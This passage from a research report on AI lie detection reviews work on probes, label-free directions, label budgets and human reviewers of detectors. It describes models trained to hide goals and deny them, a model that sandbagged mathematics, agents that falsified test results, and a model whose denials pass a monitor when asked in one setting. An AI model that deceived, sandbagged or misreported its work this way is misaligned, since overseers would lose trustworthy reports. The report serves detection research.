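Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on the same types of models, trained to lie, on which earlier detectors had failed. On seven of these models and one of their own, the probes had to distinguish a false denial of a hidden goal from an honest denial of a goal the model didn't have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models and above 0.8 for two more. The exception, at 0.63, was a model trained to do badly at mathematics. The researchers give evidence that this model may not have believed it had that goal when asked.

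Varied data therefore seem to help a great deal, although Moustafa and colleagues never got the best result by mixing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They used only 1,000 examples from that mixture, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising at about 153,000 examples in tests on software agents that secretly pursued a second task.

A much simpler method did just as well on the hidden goals, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the most flexible probe. It compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model is asked whether it responded truthfully, even if the model then gives the false reply. So a developer may not always need a trained probe, as long as the model's probabilities can still be used to detect the lie.

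Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. Their probe separated false denials to business customers from honest ones almost perfectly. When a free user asked the model about the goal, however, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting, in which case the denial isn't a lie, but it would still mislead an inspector who asked as a free user.

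### Detectors that need no labelled lies

If labels are unreliable, a developer might try to build a detector without labeling any lies. Al Zami and colleagues had models play deceptive and honest roles, then subtracted the average activation for the honest roles from the average for the deceptive ones. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and an answer scores higher the further it lies along that direction. On five *Liars' Bench* datasets for Llama, this persona direction had an average AUROC of 0.899, compared with 0.778 for an instruction-pair probe at the same layer.

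But it responded largely to wording, at least where models lied about what they knew. A model can say "I do not know the answer" whether or not it knows. To distinguish the two cases, Al Zami and colleagues built a second direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial after every question, so the examples could differ only in the questions and in whether the model knew the answer.

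They tested both directions on lies and honest denials that had the same wording. The last column shows how high a randomly chosen direction could plausibly score.

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
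| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

Random directions can separate lies from honest denials surprisingly well because the two answer different questions. The knowledge direction outperforms them on Llama and Mistral, but only barely on Qwen. The Gemma test had just 34 lies, too few to tell whether it does so there.

The approach did less well outside *Liars' Bench*. On eight datasets from a lie-detection competition called Aletheia's Quest, the sum of the two directions averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th of 30. An ordinary instruction-pair probe scored 0.784 and would have placed fifth. The winner of one track used the suspected model's judgment of its own transcript.

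Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, compared a different label-free method directly with human supervision. Their method searches for a set of labels that fit together, according to the model. It starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or changes one at a time to raise this score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

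Mutual predictability is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept. A contradiction occurs, for example, when two different answers to the same question are both labelled true. The weight α sets how much mutual predictability counts relative to contradictions.

The method matched training on true labels at judging true-or-false claims about common misconceptions and checking solutions to mathematics problems. It beat training on human labels at judging which chatbot reply was more helpful and harmless.

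One of their tests closely resembles the situation of the raters in this report, although it did not involve deception. The task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people labelled 48 training pairs and were right 53.8% of the time. The label-free method reached 80%, the same as with true labels, while prompting the model with the human labels did much worse. This shows that a model can have a strong signal on a task where people do little better than chance. The result is weaker evidence about training on human labels in bulk, because by the earlier formula, 48 labels of that quality contain less information than a single correct one.

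The method has to rely on whatever concept stands out most to the model. When Wen and colleagues secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, it did no better than guessing. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of such methods and found none reliable when another feature was more prominent than truth, when one label was much more common than the other, or when some questions had no clear answer. A collection of chatbot answers could easily have all three problems, because persuasive style is prominent, lies are rare, and some misleading answers are hard to classify.

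### Lies that nobody constructed

Detectors seem to get more usable evidence from AI systems than human judges get from human speakers. On *Liars' Bench*, Al Zami and colleagues' persona direction caught 47% of Llama's lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's review caught the same share of lies but also mistook 39% of true statements for lies. If 10% of answers were deceptive, 84% of the detector's flags would be correct, compared with 12% of the judges'. To set that threshold, though, a developer needs answers from the same setting that are known to be honest.

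Researchers asked or trained models to tell most of these lies, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested some that arose outside such experiments. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, even though they can answer the same questions truthfully. On 90 such questions, all four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 for every model but the smallest. This is some of the best evidence that probes trained on constructed lies can detect lies that weren't constructed. The test was easier than everyday use would be, because Hollinsworth and colleagues had another language model label the answers and kept only those it rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

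*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that use software tools under pressure. The probes read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of a Gemini model's work, so they had no access to the internal state of the model that had deceived. For falsified results, the AUROC was 0.979, but the probe caught only 18.9% of the deceptive transcripts at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, and 56.8% at a threshold that flagged 2%. A probe with a nearly perfect AUROC can therefore miss most deception if a developer can tolerate very few false alarms.

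Spontaneous lies could also be harder to detect than constructed ones. To make their trained liars, Cooney and colleagues had a model follow a written description of its secret and then trained it on the results, so its lies may still resemble lies told on instruction. A deployed model might instead learn to deceive because deception earned rewards, and its activations could differ. None of the models in their study had been trained against a detector, and such training could favour lies that the detector misses.

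## What true labels and better questions to raters add

A detector trained on raters' marks will disagree with them about some answers. If it flags an answer that most raters believed, it may have caught a lie they missed, or it may have learned something irrelevant. A developer can use a modest number of true labels to find out which, but can't use the marks, because their accuracy is in doubt. True labels are also useful for training. The developer may get better marks from the same raters by asking them a different question.

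### Why unlabelled answers can't settle the disagreement

Li and Cai, whose theory describes which errors a student inherits, also proved that even unlimited unlabelled data may not be enough to tell whether the student has improved on its supervisor. Their proof compares two hypothetical worlds that differ only in the true labels. In both, each case has three features, u, z and v, each randomly +1 or −1. The supervisor gives each case the label 2u + z + v. The student can represent only u and z, so it learns 2u + z.

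| Truth | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −(u/2 + v) | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training does harm in the first world and good in the second. But the cases, the supervisor's labels and the student's predictions are identical in both, so the developer can't use them to tell which world they are in. Without true labels, any method for judging whether training helps will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds.

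Li and Cai also show how little is missing. The student's improvement over its supervisor is

gain = average of label² − average of prediction² − 2 × average of truth × (label − prediction)

A developer can calculate the first two averages without true labels, and here they are 6 and 5. The last average is +1 in the first world and −1 in the second, which gives gains of −1 and +3. The developer can estimate the last average from a random sample of cases with true labels. In this example one true label would be enough, because the product inside the last average is positive for every case in the first world and negative for every case in the second.

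In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 true labels were enough to judge a whole group of supervisors correctly 90% of the time if the student had discarded the same component from all their labels. When the discarded components were unrelated, the number needed rose from 175 for two supervisors to 749 for 256 supervisors. Real cases are noisier, and halving the gain a developer wants to detect quadruples the number of true labels needed.

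### How large the test has to be

For yes-or-no verdicts, an ordinary sample-size formula gives the answer. Suppose that raters are right 54% of the time on an even mix of honest and deceptive answers, and that the detector is really right 60% of the time. The developer wants at most a 5% chance of approving a detector that is no better than the raters, and an 80% chance of approving this one:

cases = ((1.645 × √(0.54 × 0.46) + 0.842 × √(0.60 × 0.40)) / 0.06)² ≈ 420

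The detector passes if it is right on at least 244 of the 420 cases. A detector with 70% accuracy would need a test of about 60 cases, while one with 57% accuracy would need about 1,700.

This treats the raters' 54% accuracy as known. If the developer has to measure a rater on the same cases, and the rater's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, the test grows to about 840 cases. Only the 415 or so where the two disagree need true labels, because cases where they agree don't favour either.

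Finding the cases may take more work than the formula suggests. A balanced test of 420 needs 210 deceptive answers, and if 10% of a chatbot's answers are deceptive, someone has to check about 2,100 to find them. Rare kinds of deception will still have few examples. One that occurs in one answer in a thousand would appear about twice among the 2,100, with a 12% chance of not appearing at all.

### Why true labels can be hard to get

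Researchers can sometimes get a true label just by checking the test log. Smith and colleagues argue that true labels are much harder to get for strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to create a false belief because that serves some goal. To label such a case, a researcher has to know what the system believed and what it was trying to achieve.

A stick insect fools predators without intending to, while a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be closer to the insect. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the other party seems to believe and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

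Role-play raises a different doubt, because a model that treats a scene as fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty in language models, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers.

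A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it was very hard to persuade it otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They think the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its false claim to be Qwen was sincere.

All these cases share a problem of inference. An observer who knows what an animal wants can often work out what it believes from what it does. But researchers are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and in a plain conversation the model can act only by making more statements.

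Two papers from 2026 suggest the problem remains. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the case for strategic deception as only "weakly plausible", because most studies prompted or strongly guided the models. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* adds that even good evidence of a deceptive mechanism doesn't show that the goal behind it is the model's own, since training or the prompt may have supplied it.

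### Ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these difficulties and find all of them useful but incomplete. Researchers could look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its motive for making them. Such statements are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. They could also study deception in everyday use, where a model's actions may contradict its words, although such cases have many possible explanations. Or they could train a detector on simple lies and hope that it works on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object only that nobody could currently show that it had worked.

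Labels can also come from a model's written reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this for their models with hidden goals, keeping only the lies that a monitor of the reasoning flagged and the honest denials that it didn't. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models. But a detector that does well on these labels may only recognise deception that a model spells out, which a more capable model might not do.

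Cooney and colleagues reply by separating a weak hope for lie detectors, which they think is plausible, from a strong one, which they think is well out of reach. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many, and it is useful even if it responds to general misbehaviour. Researchers can then test it on models that demonstrably do something harmful, without proving what the models believe. Under the strong hope, a detector would support claims such as "this model does not believe it has that goal" with at least 95% confidence.

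A developer who wants to catch false reports about software tests needs only the weak hope to hold. The log supplies the true label, and checking a few hundred reports is ordinary work. Smith and colleagues say that detecting a clearly specified behaviour is a useful target and may be far more tractable. Passing such a test shows that a detector beats its raters on false reports, but not that it would catch a model that schemes against its developer.

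### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

True labels can also be used for training, but they have to come out of the same budget as raters' marks. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this tradeoff on yes-or-no language tasks in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, supplied weak labels at a notional $0.10 each, and correct labels cost $1 each. Mallen and Belrose trained Llama-3 8B on the weak labels and then on the correct ones, looking for the best mix at each budget.

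| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

At $257, a 90% share of weak labels means about 1,220 weak labels for $122 and 135 correct ones for $135, an almost even split of the money. The weak labels provide most of the improvement, until adding more hardly helps, and the correct labels then improve the model further. A smaller budget doesn't buy enough weak labels to reach that point, while with a much larger one, correct labels alone can be enough.

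Mallen and Belrose also gained up to five percentage points at the same cost by putting two labelled examples in the prompt. Using the correct labels on the cases where the half-trained model was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a cost of $257. Larger models seemed to need fewer correct labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a test of general knowledge after training on ten correct labels, which suggests that today's much stronger models might need very few for tasks they already understand.

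The weak labels in these experiments were much more accurate than raters' marks, at 70.2% on the general-knowledge test. By the formula for random errors, about six such labels are worth one correct label, so at a tenth of the price they are better value. At 54% accuracy, it takes 156 raters' marks to match one correct label, so ten marks bought for the same money are worth only about a sixteenth of a correct label.

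Marks can still be good value if true labels are expensive enough. Suppose a mark costs $0.10 and a true label costs $20 because someone has to rerun the software (both prices are invented). With $10,000 the developer can buy 500 true labels, or 100,000 marks that are worth about 640 true labels if the raters' errors are random. The marks are slightly better value at these prices, but would be worse if a true label cost less than $15.60. However, testing the detector on 420 cases with true labels takes $8,400 of the budget, leaving enough for 16,000 marks, worth about 100 true labels. The developer could use the 420 labels for training as well through cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the labels and tests on the rest.

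### When extra marks do harm

If raters share their errors, adding their weak labels can make a detector worse, even when the labels are free. Xu, James and Ryu (2026) found this with medical images in *From Theory to Decision Rule*. They trained smaller networks on a mix of correct labels from experts and weak labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that links pictures to text.

| Images | Weak labels help below | Largest loss of AUROC above that |
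|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | About 100 expert labels | 0.10 |
| Skin lesions | 20 to 50 expert labels | 0.14 |
| Chest X-rays | 250 to 500 expert labels | 0.08 |

When there are few expert labels, adding weak ones reduces the influence of chance. Once there are enough expert labels for the network to outperform BiomedCLIP without them, the weak labels pull it back toward BiomedCLIP's mistakes. On the tissue slides, six networks of very different sizes levelled off between 0.841 and 0.865 when weak labels dominated, so a bigger network didn't help. The order of training may explain part of the contrast with Mallen and Belrose, who trained on the correct labels last and could undo some of the damage from the weak ones.

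Xu and colleagues also replaced BiomedCLIP's mistakes with the same number of random ones. With random mistakes, AUROC was 0.08 to 0.20 higher on tissue slides and skin lesions. It was slightly lower on chest X-rays, because BiomedCLIP's rough distinction between normal and abnormal carried over from one disease to another. Shared errors are therefore usually, but not always, worse than random ones.

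Their practical rule is to train a detector on true labels alone, and to add the weak labels only if that detector scores lower than the weak labeller on held-back cases. This check needs only 10 to 50 true labels, which are kept out of training. The rule was right in 39 of 42 comparisons, including all 30 in which the difference was statistically significant.

The relevant benchmark for raters is the score of a large crowd, which the earlier estimate put at 59%. If that is about right, adding raters' marks would begin to hurt a detector trained on true labels alone even before that detector was very good.

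### Asking about detail instead of deception

Raters may know more than they express in their verdicts. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, ran nine studies in which many participants judged only how detailed a statement was. In the first three, participants read students' alibis for their time on campus. Half of the students were telling the truth, and the other half had just staged the theft of an exam. Some participants rated how truthful each alibi was, and others rated how detailed it was or how easily someone could verify it, for instance with camera footage or a card payment.

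| Study | What participants did | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3, averaged ratings of 64 alibis | Rated truthfulness | 50% to 52% |
| | Rated detail | 65% to 67% |
| | Rated verifiability | 69% to 70% |
| 6, live interviews with 44 people | Rated detail, with a fixed cut-off | 79% |
| 8, binary verdicts | Considered four cues, including detail | 54.3% |
| | Considered detail only | 58.9% |
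| 9, binary verdicts | Considered four cues, including detail | 59.1% |
| | Considered detail only | 66.4% |

The top rows are especially relevant to training because they use the average rating of each alibi, which is what a developer would train a detector to predict. Averaging hardly helped when participants rated truthfulness. But when similar participants rated the same alibis for detail, their ratings separated lies from truths fairly well.

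The results depended heavily on which cue people rated. In a study with videos, participants scored truthful statements much higher than lies for detail, with a gap of 1.73 standard deviations, but the gap for averted eyes was only 0.21. These figures measure how consistently people scored truths and lies differently, not how often a single verdict was right. Telling participants that the purpose was to detect lies made little difference, so it wouldn't have to be hidden from raters.

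The claim that one cue is better than several has held up less well. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the last two studies with 549 new participants. Those who judged detail and followed a fixed rule were right 67% of the time, against 64.2% for those who considered four cues, a smaller advantage than in the original. Without a fixed rule, people who judged detail alone were right 62.4% of the time, slightly worse than with four cues, so Study 8's result didn't replicate. But every group considered detail and did much better than the usual 54%. For a developer, a guided question and a fixed cut-off probably matter more than the number of cues.

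Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, ran three further studies with 109, 88 and 144 participants. Verschuere was one of the researchers, so these studies are less independent than Zickfeld and Elbæk's. People who used the detail rule were more accurate than unguided judges in all three. Watching a video instead of reading the text didn't reduce their accuracy, but accuracy fell somewhat when truthful speakers looked away and liars held the viewer's gaze. A misleading impression can evidently influence how raters judge detail.

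If marks were right 66.4% of the time and their errors were random, each would be worth about 17 ordinary marks. But the errors wouldn't be random, because people who all judge how detailed an account is will make the same mistake about an honest person who gives a vague one. Collecting more marks couldn't make a detector more accurate than judging by detail allows.

### Would detail work for AI text?

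Lob and colleagues give two reasons why detail is a sign of truth in these studies. People who lived through an event can draw on their memory of it, and liars avoid details that someone might check. Neither reason obviously applies to a chatbot, which has no memory of walking across a campus and can invent a file name or a statistic as easily as it can report one. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the models that learned to mislead readers did so partly with invented statistics, so a rater who rewarded detail would have trusted them more.

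In the festival game, the deceptive chatbot tended to write less than the truthful one, which is slight evidence the other way. It was concealing its part in a crime, much like the students with their alibis. Verschuere and colleagues limit their claim to accounts of past events by people who are able and willing to give details, and they expect that liars with more at stake might add details to seem credible.

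Asking about verifiability looks more promising for AI text, provided that raters actually check. The students' raters judged only whether someone could verify an alibi. A rater of a chatbot's report can open the log and answer a narrower question, such as whether all the tests passed. The answer would be close to a true label, and the rater wouldn't have to judge anyone's honesty. This may not work in practice, since the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers failed to improve on its accuracy. But comparing a specific claim with a specific document should be easier than open-ended research.

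### When people can overrule the detector

Many organisations would want a person to review a detector's verdicts before acting on them. In experiments on human lies, such reviewers have mostly made the verdicts worse.

For *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020), Kleinberg and Verschuere collected 1,640 statements about people's plans for the coming week. About half of the writers described their own plans, and the others pretended that someone else's plan was theirs. A classifier trained on true labels correctly classified 69% of new statements. The researchers then showed the statements to 586 people, offered them a bonus for each correct judgment, and averaged about three judgments per statement.

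| Who decided | Accuracy | Lies caught | Truths recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to change the classifier's score | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People who could move it by up to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who could change the score mostly moved it toward "truthful", whether or not the statement was a lie. They also didn't help where the classifier was unsure. On the 180 statements it gave a 40% to 60% chance of being deceptive, the classifier was right 62% of the time, and people who could overrule it were right 55% of the time.

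These people didn't know how accurate the classifier was, which might explain why they ignored it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* reports a later experiment with 373 people who did know. They judged statements about car accidents, operations and missed deadlines, each shown with the verdict of a fictitious AI system that was right either 89% or 54% of the time. With the accurate system, people's judgments had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the system alone. With the weak system, people's AUROC was 0.57 and the system's was 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

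People resisted accusations most, shifting "deceptive" verdicts an average of 19 points toward truthful on a 100-point scale, but "truthful" verdicts only 5 points the other way. The more confident the accusation, the further they moved from it. Some of this could be an artefact, because their own slider started in the middle, which was further from a confident verdict. But confident "truthful" verdicts were just as far from the middle, and people's shifts away from those didn't grow in the same way. People who thought they were better than the system at spotting lies also departed from its verdicts more.

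The paper also describes an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which people who chose to see an algorithm's predictions were more likely to accept a prediction that someone was lying than people who were shown the predictions automatically. A reviewer who asks for the detector's prediction may therefore use it better than one who always has it on screen.

When lies are rare, reviewers can raise overall accuracy by accusing fewer people, even if their accusations are less reliable. If only 10% of the statements in Kleinberg and Verschuere's study had been lies, and the rates in the table had stayed the same, the classifier would have been 62% accurate and reviewers who could overrule it 71% accurate. But only 10% of the reviewers' accusations would have been right, no better than accusing people at random, compared with 17% of the classifier's. A company that tracked only accuracy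 would wrongly conclude that its reviewers were improving the detector.

A company that retrains its detector on reviewers' corrections would also feed these mistakes back into it. Retraining would penalize the detector for every lie it caught but a reviewer excused, and over time its judgments would become more like those of the raters it had outperformed.
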